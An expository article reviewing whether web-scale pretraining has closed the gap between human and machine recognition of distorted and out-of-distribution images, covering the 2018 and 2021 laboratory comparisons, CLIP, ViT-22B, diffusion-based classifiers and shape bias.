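# Has large-scale pretraining closed the gap between humans and machines in recognizing out-of-distribution images?

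## What the gap was and what large-scale pretraining changed

Image classification is the task of naming the main object in a picture. People can do it in a fraction of a second, and can still do it when the picture is blurry, grainy or a pencil drawing. Neural networks learn the task from examples. By 2015 a network had beaten the measured human score on ordinary photographs, but networks of that generation did badly on many unusual pictures that people recognized easily. From 2021 on, models trained on hundreds of millions of web images began to match or beat people on many of those pictures. Even with these scores, it is hard to say how far the gap has closed, partly because it is hard to know what the newer models saw in training.

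### How classifiers learn, and how researchers test them

A classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each category it knows. Training gradually adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to improve a quantity, called the training objective, computed over a set of example images. In the standard case, a human annotator has labelled every example, and training reduces the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Through the 2010s, the examples usually came from ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, over a hundred of which are dog breeds.

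A network could memorise its training examples, so researchers hold some images back. They split one collection at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this procedure assumes both parts come from the same distribution, so any accidental regularity in the training images is also present in the test images. If most cows in the collection stand on grass, a network can score well on "cow" by detecting grass. The random split won't reveal this shortcut, but testing the network on a photo of a cow on a beach will.

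The same authors built a toy case. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. On new images with the same layout the network did very well. At least three rules would have produced that score: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Then they moved the shapes around, and accuracy fell to guessing. The network had learned position. (A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, could not have taken this particular shortcut, but it has others open to it.)

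High accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs therefore shows that a network has found some rule that works on photographs like ImageNet's. Finding out which rule requires images that break the accidental regularities. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image differs systematically from the images a model trained on, though its correct label is still clear in principle. A distribution shift is a particular way of differing. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of images, while $P(Y|X)$, the label that belongs to a given image, stays the same. OOD accuracy is the share of OOD images that a model or a person classifies correctly.

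Three examples show how different shifts can be:

- Added noise. A program takes a photograph of a dog and changes the brightness of every pixel by a small random amount. The dog is still there, in the same pose, under a layer of grain.
- A sketch. Someone has drawn the dog in black lines on white paper. The outline survives, but fur, colour and background are gone.
- An overturned chair. The photograph is sharp and nobody has altered it, but the chair lies on its side in a room where chairs seldom are. *ObjectNet*, a test set that Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, consists of household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Object detectors performed 40–45% worse on it than on other benchmarks.

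Noise is a synthetic shift, made by processing an existing image. The sketch and the chair are natural shifts, which come from collecting new images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) review earlier work and note that several techniques that help on synthetic shifts don't give consistent gains on natural ones.

### The gap before 2021

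Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) made the standard measurement of the old gap in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They tested people and three ImageNet-trained networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) on photographs altered in twelve ways, and collected 82,880 human responses. All three networks were convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

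The observers, mostly five or six students per experiment, sat in a dark room with their heads on a chin rest. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern. Observers then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen categories, such as knife, bear or truck. The experimenters deliberately kept the viewing time short because the networks process an image in a single forward pass, while the brain can use feedback signals to process it further. The noise pattern limits this feedback as far as an experimenter can. "Human accuracy" here therefore means accuracy after a brief glimpse. For the networks, the experimenters added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes belonging to each of the sixteen categories and chose the category with the highest total. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

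People and networks did about equally well on two of the twelve alterations, removing colour and inverting it. People did slightly better on low contrast and on two manipulations of the image's spatial frequencies. They led by more on the other seven: uniform noise (the grain described above), blur, a filter that leaves only fine detail, rotation by quarter turns, and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles an image so that it looks somewhat like something seen at the edge of vision.

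*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), a preliminary version of the study, gives exact figures for a partly different set of three networks. The noise test started with grey, low-contrast images. Moderate noise raised or lowered each pixel's brightness by up to a tenth of the full range.

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with moderate noise |
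|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

Two of the three networks started ahead of the human observers, but all three ended far behind. The eidolon test had a similar result. At the distortion strength where the difference was largest, people scored 75.3% and the networks averaged 38.3%. The low-contrast results were less one-sided because VGG-16 did about as well as people. As noise grew, the networks came to give the same one or two answers whatever the picture showed. In the 2018 experiments, ResNet-152 labeled almost every heavily noisy image a bottle, while people who could no longer see the object spread their guesses over all the categories.

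A second set of experiments in the 2018 paper showed that the CNN architecture could cope with noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50, a common CNN, from scratch on each type of distortion. Each network beat the human observers by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on.

These specialist networks did not generalize, though. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true, although the two noises look much alike to a person. Training on more kinds of image did not help either. Networks trained on eight kinds at once, with one of the two noises left out, reached 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it.

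They concluded that training on distortions could not be the general answer, because the number of possible distortions has no limit. People seemed to have something else. One objection is that people do get this sort of training, from fog, snow, dusk and dirty windows. The 2017 version addresses this with eidolons, which observers recognised well even though hardly anyone can have seen them before. That reply is fair for eidolons but weaker for blur and low contrast, where a lifetime of exposure could account for a good part of the human lead.

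These networks date from 2012 to 2016 and were trained only on ImageNet. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses the images and human responses as its main benchmark. But Radford and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that most of the studies documenting such failures had tested only ImageNet-trained models. The failures might therefore come from deep learning, from ImageNet, or from some combination of the two.

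### What changed with web-scale data

They could test this with their own model, CLIP, which differed from the older networks in several respects, most visibly in the amount of training data. The team searched public web sources for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 per term. This produced 400 million images with captions, about 300 times the size of ImageNet. CLIP went through the collection 32 times during training. They calculate that this would take 405 years at one image per second, so any gains CLIP made took far more examples than people need. The CLIP dataset is proprietary, but LAION, a family of public datasets collected from the web in a similar way, now ranges from hundreds of millions to billions of image-caption pairs.

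Captions also replaced labels. An annotator who labels an ImageNet photograph picks from a fixed list, whereas a caption can mention anything. To make use of captions, CLIP trains two networks together, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and rewards the model for telling which caption belongs to which image. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for that of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, and let $s_{ij} = e^{t}\,u_i \cdot v_j$ be their similarity, with $t$ a number that the model also learns. The objective is to minimise

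$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term trains the model to pick the right caption for an image, and the second trains it to pick the right image for a caption. With $N = 32{,}768$, each image has one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

A model of this kind can classify images without training on the classes in question. It receives the class names as text, and the name whose vector is closest to the image's is taken as the answer. Zero-shot testing means testing a model on a task without further training for it. In this kind of test, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's own training images. Pretraining is the first, general round of training on a large dataset, and fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on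 a smaller, specific dataset. Vision-language models take images and text together. They include CLIP and chat models that accept images, such as GPT-4o.

The third change was a new architecture, the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. A CNN instead builds up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Radford and colleagues trained five CNN and three transformer versions of CLIP and found that the transformers used computing power about three times more efficiently.

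Results on unusual images improved sharply at about the same time. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, reported that the best models now exceeded human accuracy on most of their seventeen sets of altered images. Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet-trained ResNet doesn't show whether the much larger training set caused the improvement, because the two models differ in nearly every other way too. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, list five candidate causes besides architecture: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions during training, the use of text at test time, and the matching objective. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treated the cause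 as an open question.

The changes did not always occur together, so it may be possible to separate their effects. Before CLIP, other groups had trained CNNs to predict hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. This work used web-scale data but not full captions or transformers. It was also not obvious beforehand that more data would help models recognize out-of-distribution images. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by a few orders of magnitude, because large datasets have systematic biases of their own.

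### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

An image is out-of-distribution only relative to a training set. In the 2018 noise experiments, uniform noise was a shift for a network trained on clean photographs but ordinary input for the specialist trained on noisy ones. The specialist's superhuman score was therefore no evidence of how it would handle a new distortion.

Web-scale training may have a similar effect without anyone intending it. People often upload blurry, grainy and badly compressed pictures, so a test built from such flaws can stop being out-of-distribution when the training set grows from ImageNet to the web, as Li and colleagues argue. This may happen to only part of a benchmark. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably been trained on many greyscale and low-contrast images, but probably not on eidolons. They could only estimate this because they had no access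 to the dataset.

CLIP can still do poorly on images unlike those it was trained on. On MNIST, an old and easy set of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, worse than a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, searched its training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to address brittle generalisation itself and instead relies on training data so varied that every test image will resemble something in it, which they called "a naive assumption".

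A rise in OOD accuracy might mean that models have become better at handling unfamiliar images, or that fewer images are unfamiliar to them. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants photographs sorted correctly, because a model that has seen every common kind of blur is as useful as one that can handle blur without having seen it. But it matters a great deal for claims about how people and machines generalise. The same doubt applies to people in a milder form, and nobody can inspect everything a person has seen.

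### Three separate questions

The claim that pretraining has closed the gap runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

To compare their accuracy, people and models must classify the same images under stated conditions, and those conditions can determine whether the accuracies match. In the 2017 experiments, networks outscored people on clean colour photographs, even though people had written the labels that counted as correct. The observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues expected that the observers would have matched the networks with unlimited time and some practice.

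Whether models match people depends on the type of shift. An average over many tests can favour models even when people do much better on one of them. Even in 2018, the gap ranged from none for colour changes to very large for noise. Comparisons with people also over-represent synthetic distortions, because a program can produce them at any strength. A model that handles noise well may still fail to recognize an overturned chair.

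Researchers cannot tell from scores alone why models improved if data, architecture and objective all changed together, no matter how many models they compare. They need experiments that change one of these and hold the others fixed. They also need to separate the effects of "more data", since a larger collection has more images, more kinds of image, and more images that happen to resemble the test images.

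## The 2021 laboratory comparison on seventeen sets of altered images

Much of the case that machines have caught up with people on out-of-distribution images comes from one experiment. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 human observers on the same seventeen datasets of altered images, collecting 85,120 human responses. They released the images, responses and code as *modelvshuman*, a Python toolbox for comparing other models with the same human data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a paper from May 2026, still uses it to measure how well models generalize.

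The main finding of the 2021 comparison was that the best models outperformed people on most of the datasets. It is less clear how far this extends to human vision in general, mainly because the observers saw each image for only a fifth of a second.

### How the experiment worked

Twelve of the datasets came from the 2018 study, in which different observers saw different images. Those responses were sufficient for comparing average accuracy, but not for checking whether a person and a model fail on the same picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated the twelve experiments, showing every observer in an experiment the same images. They also collected new responses to sketches and stylized pictures, and reused existing responses for the other three datasets. They cropped the 2018 images to 224 by 224 pixels, the models' input size, so that people saw no more of a picture than the models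 did.

Each observer first took an eye test, named the sixteen categories on the answer screen and did 320 practice trials on unaltered pictures. During practice, the computer beeped at wrong or missed answers and highlighted the right one. It gave no feedback in the experiment, so observers could not learn from corrections how to recognize distorted images. Each trial followed the 2018 procedure, in which observers saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern (the mask), and clicked on one of the sixteen categories. They sat 107 cm from the monitor, and the image was about 5.6 cm wide.

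Observers worked in blocks of 80 trials, and after each block they saw their score and could rest. They earned €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 for good performance. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain low human scores.

*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) lists the sixteen categories: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck. Most people don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds, so observers couldn't be asked to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Instead, the models had to answer in the sixteen categories, which together cover 227 ImageNet classes.

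Geirhos and colleagues got such an answer from an ImageNet-trained model by averaging the probabilities of the classes within each category and choosing the category with the highest average. Averaging can give a different answer from adding because the categories differ in size. Suppose a model spreads 60% probability evenly over 100 breeds of dog and gives 10% to the only knife class. Adding would make the answer "dog", but averaging gives dog 0.6% and knife 10%, so the answer is "knife".

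This may look perverse, but it follows from Bayes' rule. ImageNet's classes are about equally common in training, so a category with a hundred classes turns up a hundred times as often as a category with one. In the experiment, every category makes up one sixteenth of the images. Write $n_c$ for the number of ImageNet classes in category $c$. A class $i$ in that category has a prior probability of $1/1000$ in training and $1/(16\,n_c)$ in the experiment. Correcting the model's output $p(i\mid x)$ for the change means multiplying it by the ratio of these two numbers. Summing over the category then gives

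$$p_{\text{test}}(c\mid x)\;\propto\;\sum_{i\in c}p(i\mid x)\,\frac{1/(16\,n_c)}{1/1000}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}p(i\mid x),$$

which is the average. The alternative was to retrain the last layer of every network on the sixteen categories. Geirhos and colleagues decided against it, since each such training run involves choices that could bias the comparison.

### The seventeen datasets

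Five datasets each apply a single manipulation:

- **Sketches**: drawings from an existing collection called ImageNet-Sketch (7 observers, 800 trials each).
- **Stylized images**: photographs whose original texture a program has replaced with the style of a painting (5 observers, 800 trials each).
- **Edges**: pictures in which a filter has kept only the edges (10 observers, 160 trials each).
- **Silhouettes**: objects reduced to a filled outline (10 observers, 160 trials each).
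- **Cue conflict**: images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks (10 observers, 1,280 trials each).

The other twelve are the distortions from 2018. Most come in several strengths, but three are either on or off. For each distortion, four observers completed 1,120 or 1,280 trials apiece.

| Dataset | What happens to the photograph | Altered levels shown | Levels counted in the scores |
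|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | It loses its colour | 1 | 1 |
| False colour | Each colour turns into its opponent | 1 | 1 |
| Power equalisation | All images get the same balance of coarse and fine detail | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | It turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 3 | 3 |
| Low contrast | Light and dark move closer together | 7 | 5 |
| Uniform noise | Every pixel changes by a random amount | 7 | 5 |
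| Low-pass | It becomes blurred | 7 | 5 |
| High-pass | Only fine detail remains | 7 | 4 |
| Phase noise | The wave patterns that make up the image shift at random | 6 | 4 |
| Eidolon I | Parts of the image scramble locally | 7 | 5 |
| Eidolon II | The same, in a second version | 7 | 4 |
| Eidolon III | The same, in a third version | 7 | 3 |

The last column includes fewer levels than the one before it because Geirhos and colleagues left out every level at which people averaged below 20% accuracy, reasoning that comparing errors with humans is futile when people are only guessing. They also left out the unaltered version of each dataset because it doesn't test out-of-distribution recognition. Of the 61 altered levels, 41 remain. A model's OOD accuracy is its average over the remaining levels and the five single manipulations, with all seventeen datasets weighted equally.

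### The accuracy scores

The 52 models are 24 standard CNNs trained on ImageNet and 28 others that differ from them in training data, architecture or objective. The table lists some of the models.

| Model | Architecture | Training images | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | CNN | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L (14M) | Vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| *People* | | | *between 70.8% and 73.3%* |
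| CLIP | Vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ViT-L | Vision transformer | about 1 million | 70.6% |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | CNN | 940 million | 69.8% |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | CNN | 940 million | 67.7% |
| BiT-M ResNet-50 | CNN | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | about 1 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | CNN | about 1 million | 43.4% |

Geirhos and colleagues plot the human average without printing its value. Their chart ranks people between CLIP and the ViT-L trained on 14 million images, so the human average must lie between those two models' scores. Only two of the 52 models are more accurate than people. One is Noisy Student, a CNN that learned from images whose labels another network had guessed, and it leads people by about ten points or more. The other leads by 2.5 points at most.

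Training on more data clearly raised scores. The weakest of the twelve models trained on more than the standard ImageNet scored 65.4%, while the best of the 24 standard CNNs scored 62.1%. But a ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone came within a fraction of a point of CLIP, so extra data was not the only way to improve.

Two other methods, self-supervised learning and adversarial training, helped less than their supporters had hoped. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels. Five of the eight self-supervised models scored between 46.8% and 57.1%, well inside the range of the standard CNNs. The other three, all versions of SimCLR, did better, but a control experiment showed that this came from the way SimCLR alters its training images. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. Networks trained this way resist such attacks,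 but the one with the strongest adversarial training scored only 50.1%, and rotating images by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half.

An average can also match the human average while the pattern underneath it differs. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the accuracy difference,

$$A(m)=\underset{d}{\text{mean}}\;\underset{h}{\text{mean}}\;\underset{c}{\text{mean}}\;\bigl[a_{d,c}(h)-a_{d,c}(m)\bigr]^2 .$$

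Here $a_{d,c}$ is accuracy on dataset $d$ at level $c$, and $h$ is one of the observers who saw that dataset. The formula takes the gap between the model $m$ and one observer at one level, squares it, and averages over levels, observers and datasets. Because the gap is squared, a model that is ten points more accurate than people gets the same value as one that is ten points less accurate.

CLIP had the smallest difference of all 52 models, at 0.023. The square root of that is 0.15, so CLIP was typically about 15 points above or below an individual observer at a given level, even though its overall average was almost the same as people's. Some of this gap is ordinary variation between observers. Noisy Student's 0.040 corresponds to 20 points, and ResNet-50's 0.087 to almost 30.

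### Where models led and where people led

The best models were more accurate than people on twelve of the seventeen datasets: stylized images, greyscale, false colour, low contrast, high-pass, phase noise, power equalisation, rotation, uniform noise and the three eidolon sets. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict and low-pass (blurred) images.

Some of the twelve datasets are weak evidence that machines have caught up. People and ImageNet-trained networks were already about level on greyscale and false colour in 2018, so there was little gap to close. The three eidolon datasets are versions of one distortion but are counted separately. A claim about "most datasets" therefore depends on how finely the distortions are divided.

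The seven distortions on which people clearly outperformed models in 2018 are a better test. They are uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and three eidolon distortions. By 2021, the best models outperformed people on all of them except blur. That is a large change in three years, and it includes the eidolons, which were probably uncommon in the models' training data.

The five datasets on which people led all preserve an object's shape but make its texture less useful. Sketches, silhouettes and edge images keep the outline and remove most of the surface detail. Blur removes fine texture but leaves the overall shape. Cue-conflict images have the texture of a different object. This fits the idea that people make better use of shape than the models did. Stylized images are an exception, because the best models beat people on them even though their texture is also misleading.

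Cue-conflict images, such as one with a dog's shape and a clock's texture, have no obviously correct label, but the scores count the shape as right. People do well partly because they also favour shape. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports an average human shape bias of 96% on these images, with individual observers between 92% and 99%. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of those that follow either cue. A model that answers "clock" is marked wrong even though it has correctly recognized the texture. The human lead here is a real difference in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that people can recognize something that models can't.

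Four of the five datasets on which people lead are single manipulations, and the fifth is a graded distortion. Graded distortions dominate the average because they make up twelve of the seventeen datasets. People would probably have ranked higher on a benchmark with twelve kinds of drawing and five kinds of noise.

### What the choice of levels does to the averages

The comparison left out the levels of alteration at which people scored below 20%. A researcher could use such a rule to hide inconvenient results, and here it removed 20 of the 61 altered levels. Guessing among sixteen categories gives 6.25%, so people could score below the cut-off and still do better than chance. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same human responses and found people significantly above chance in 54 of 65 altered conditions, but not in the other eleven. The rule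 therefore probably removed several levels at which people could still make something out.

The rule cannot have hidden a large human advantage, though. People scored below 20% at every level it removed, so any lead they had over a model there was under 20 points. A model could have led people by far more, so if the rule distorts the averages, it most likely favours people. Blur might be a small exception, since the rule dropped the two strongest levels of blur, and Xu and colleagues found that people often outperform models on strongly blurred images.

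Leaving out the unaltered images also helps people in the comparison. Xu and colleagues found that models typically exceed human accuracy on images with little or no distortion. But a model that starts ahead on clear pictures can stay ahead on altered ones by losing no more accuracy than people do. In the 2017 noise test, VGG-16 scored nine points more than people before any noise was added. Noisy Student's lead on altered images is similar, at about ten points, so it may reflect an advantage on photographs in general more than a special ability to cope with distortion.

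In the earlier experiments, networks that were more accurate than people on undistorted images fell far behind them as soon as noise was added. A model that stays ahead under distortion has closed the gap that Geirhos and colleagues set out to measure. But calling this "superhuman robustness" would be too strong unless the model also loses less accuracy than people do as the distortion grows.

### Few observers, many trials

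The total of 90 observers covers all the experiments. Each of the twelve graded datasets had four observers, 48 in all, and the five single manipulations had 42 between them. "Human accuracy" on any one distortion is therefore usually the average of four people.

Testing a few observers on very many trials each, under tightly controlled conditions, is called a small-N design. It is normal practice in psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on the stimulus. The alternative is to recruit hundreds of people online for a few trials each. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the laboratory gives them millisecond timing, calibrated screens (essential for low-contrast images), a fixed viewing distance, tested eyesight and undistracted observers. A distracted person using a dim laptop would score lower for reasons that have little to do with vision, which would make the machines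 look better by comparison.

Four people are still only four people. At most distortion levels, an observer saw 160 images. If the observer's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error from chance alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{160}}\approx 0.036,$$

or 3.6 percentage points. Averaging over dozens of levels makes this much smaller. More trials do not remove differences between people, however, and those matter for a single dataset, where replacing one unusually good observer could shift the human average noticeably.

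In the overall ranking, Noisy Student's lead over people is far too large to be explained by which observers took part. ViT-L (14M)'s lead is small enough that a different group of observers might have reversed it. CLIP and people are best described as tied.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2021 study, found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that there were too few human responses to rank many of the models by how closely their errors match people's, although the general difference between people and machines held up.

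The observers were also probably not representative of people in general, since the experimenters gave some of them course credit for taking part. A small laboratory sample of people with good eyesight can show what human vision can do under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about how much people differ.

### The 200-millisecond limit

The short exposure matters more to the headline result than any other part of the protocol. Geirhos and colleagues kept it for the same reason as in 2018. Standard image classifiers are feedforward, meaning information passes through them only once, and a brief, masked image leaves the brain little time for feedback.

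The limit on viewing time also matches an established topic in vision science, "core object recognition", which is what people can recognize in under 200 milliseconds, within a single fixation of the eye. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) restrict their review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, to this ability. A longer exposure would spoil the experiment for someone who wants to know whether a feedforward network is a good model of the brain's first response to an image.

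If the question is whether machines recognize odd images as well as people do, the time limit handicaps only the people, who could look again outside the laboratory. The models had no time limit, and a single pass through a network like ResNeXt-101 involves about a hundred layers of computation, which may not correspond to what the brain does in one sweep.

A few conditions favoured people. For example, an observer who sees 1,280 images with the same kind of distortion can get used to it, even without feedback, whereas the models did not learn during the test. Nobody has shown how large this effect was, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the disadvantage of seeing each image for only a fifth of a second.

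Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time, and in their abstract they claim only that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance" on most datasets. They omit the word "feedforward" from their closing summary, where they write that the best models match or exceed human accuracies. In a popular article, *Do machines see like humans?*, Geirhos (2022) wrote that very large datasets were enough for standard models to "reach or surpass human-level performance" on distorted images, without mentioning the time limit.

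The objection doesn't affect all seventeen datasets equally. On sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict and blur, people led after seeing each image for only 200 milliseconds. More time would hardly make them worse, so their measured lead is best read as a minimum. For the same reason, the machines' lead on the other twelve datasets is a maximum. With unlimited viewing time, that lead might remain or vanish, and the result might differ between alterations such as noise and rotation. This experiment can't show which, because it used a single exposure time. Later experiments with objects in unusual poses varied the viewing time.

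### Why some models do better

The scores show that some models reached human accuracy under this protocol, but they give much less information about why. Geirhos (2022) wrote that, contrary to his group's expectations, the amount of training data mattered more than the type of model, and a regression on the 52 models also suggested this.

The ResNet-50 models are the closest thing in the table to a controlled comparison. The standard version, trained on ImageNet, scored 55.9%. BiT-M's version, trained on 14 million images, scored 65.4%, and SWSL's, trained on 940 million, scored 67.7%. The score rose 9.5 points with the first increase in data, which was about elevenfold, but only 2.3 points with the second, which was almost seventyfold. Besides the amount of data, the versions differ in how their training images were labeled and in other details of training.

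The number of training images can't be the whole explanation. Noisy Student used fewer images than CLIP and less than a third as many as SWSL, yet it outscored both by at least twelve points. It also differed from them in architecture, labels and training method, and the experiment can't show which of these was responsible.

CLIP's answers also depend on the text that describes each category. When Jaini and colleagues tested a larger version of CLIP on the seventeen datasets using 80 different phrasings, it scored 71%, which looks human-level. With the single phrasing "A bad photo of a" followed by the category name, the same pretrained model scored 55%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50, a design from 2015.

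## Later and larger models on the same seventeen datasets

Several groups have since tested newer models on the 2021 images and compared the results with the 2021 human responses. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) also reports the human average, 72%, which was missing from the 2021 charts. Later models have beaten that figure, but the top score has hardly changed since 2021.

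### ViT-22B

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues at Google trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 4 billion images. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet at three image sizes and tested all three versions on the seventeen datasets. The last column below shows the accuracy difference defined earlier, and a lower value means accuracy closer to people's.

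| Model | OOD accuracy | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 83.7% | 0.030 |
| Noisy Student (2021 leader) | 82.9% | 0.040 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 79.8% | 0.018 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 63.9% | 0.022 |

The 224-pixel version leads people by almost 12 points but Noisy Student by only 0.8, with about thirteen times as many training images. Chance alone could produce much of that 0.8. Wolff and colleagues put the benchmark at just under 12,000 images. If a model gets 83% of them right, the standard error of its score is roughly

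$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83\times 0.17}{12{,}000}}\approx 0.0034,$$

and the standard error of the difference between two such models is about half a point. This is only a rough figure. Some datasets have just 160 images but count as much as the others, which makes the average noisier. On the other hand, both models classified the same images, which makes the comparison more precise.

Image size mattered far more. The three versions share their pretraining, yet their scores differ by up to 20 points, so the amount of data and model size can't explain the spread. It may be because the test images are only 224 pixels wide, so the versions that take larger images presumably received enlarged copies with no extra detail. Dehghani and colleagues report that ViT-22B set a record on every measure in the toolbox, but no single version set all of them. The 224-pixel version was the most accurate, the 384-pixel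 version came closest to human accuracy, and the 560-pixel version set the record for making human-like errors.

### Turning an image generator into a classifier

Jaini and colleagues tried a very different kind of model. Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti generate pictures from written descriptions, and nobody trained them to classify anything. The first two are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model receives an image with random noise added, along with its caption, and learns to recover the clean image. A caption that fits the image makes this easier, so the model can be used to test which of several labels fits best. The procedure has five steps:

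1. Resize the test image to the size the model works with (64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, 512 by 512 for Stable Diffusion).
2. Add a random amount of noise.
3. For each of the sixteen categories, have the model reconstruct the image from the noisy copy, given the text "A bad photo of a" followed by the category name.
4. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original image.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, and choose the category with the smallest average distance.

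The justification is Bayes' rule. If all categories are equally common, the most probable category for an image $x$ is the one under which $x$ itself is most probable. A diffusion model can't compute that probability exactly, but its reconstruction error gives an approximation:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k}\,p(x\mid y_k)\;\approx\;\arg\min_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\Bigl[w_t\,\bigl\lVert x-\tilde{x}_\theta(x_t,y_k,t)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

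Here $x_t$ is the image after adding noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, which runs from 0 to 1, and $\tilde{x}_\theta$ is the reconstruction for category $y_k$. The weight $w_t=e^{-7t}$ falls to 3% of its starting value by $t=0.5$, so attempts with light noise largely decide the answer. (For Stable Diffusion, $x$ is a compressed code for the image instead of its pixels.)

Parti generates an image as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the ones before, so it can compute the probability of an image under each label directly, without adding noise.

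The method doesn't work for every generator. A fourth model, Muse, scored near chance even on undistorted photographs. When it couldn't generate a convincing image for a label, it returned something close to the original, so a wrong label often had the smallest distance. The method is also slow, since the model has to produce at least one image per category, and Jaini and colleagues don't propose it for practical use.

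Imagen scored 70.6%, Stable Diffusion 68.9% and Parti 58%. Of the 52 models from 2021, only CLIP, Noisy Student and the ViT-L trained on 14 million images beat Imagen. CLIP's lead was 0.2 points and depended on using 80 phrasings of each label, while Imagen used one. Parti did about as well as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

Imagen's average is close to the human average. Unlike the 2021 leaders, it matched people on blurred images and did much worse than people on high-pass images, which Jaini and colleagues attribute to the weighting $w_t$. All three generators were considerably worse than people at recognizing rotated images, and they also had trouble drawing an upside-down dog.

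### Measuring shape bias

The generators stood out most on the cue-conflict images, which give one object the texture of another. According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a style-transfer program made the 1,280 images from 160 shape sources and only 48 texture sources. In 80 of them shape and texture belong to the same category, so researchers leave those out when they calculate shape bias. With $n_s$ answers that name the shape and $n_t$ that name the texture,

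$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

| Observer or model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| *People* | *96%* | *72%* |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 80% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 78% | 43% |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 57% | 71% |
| ViT-L (14M) | 42% | 73% |
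| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |

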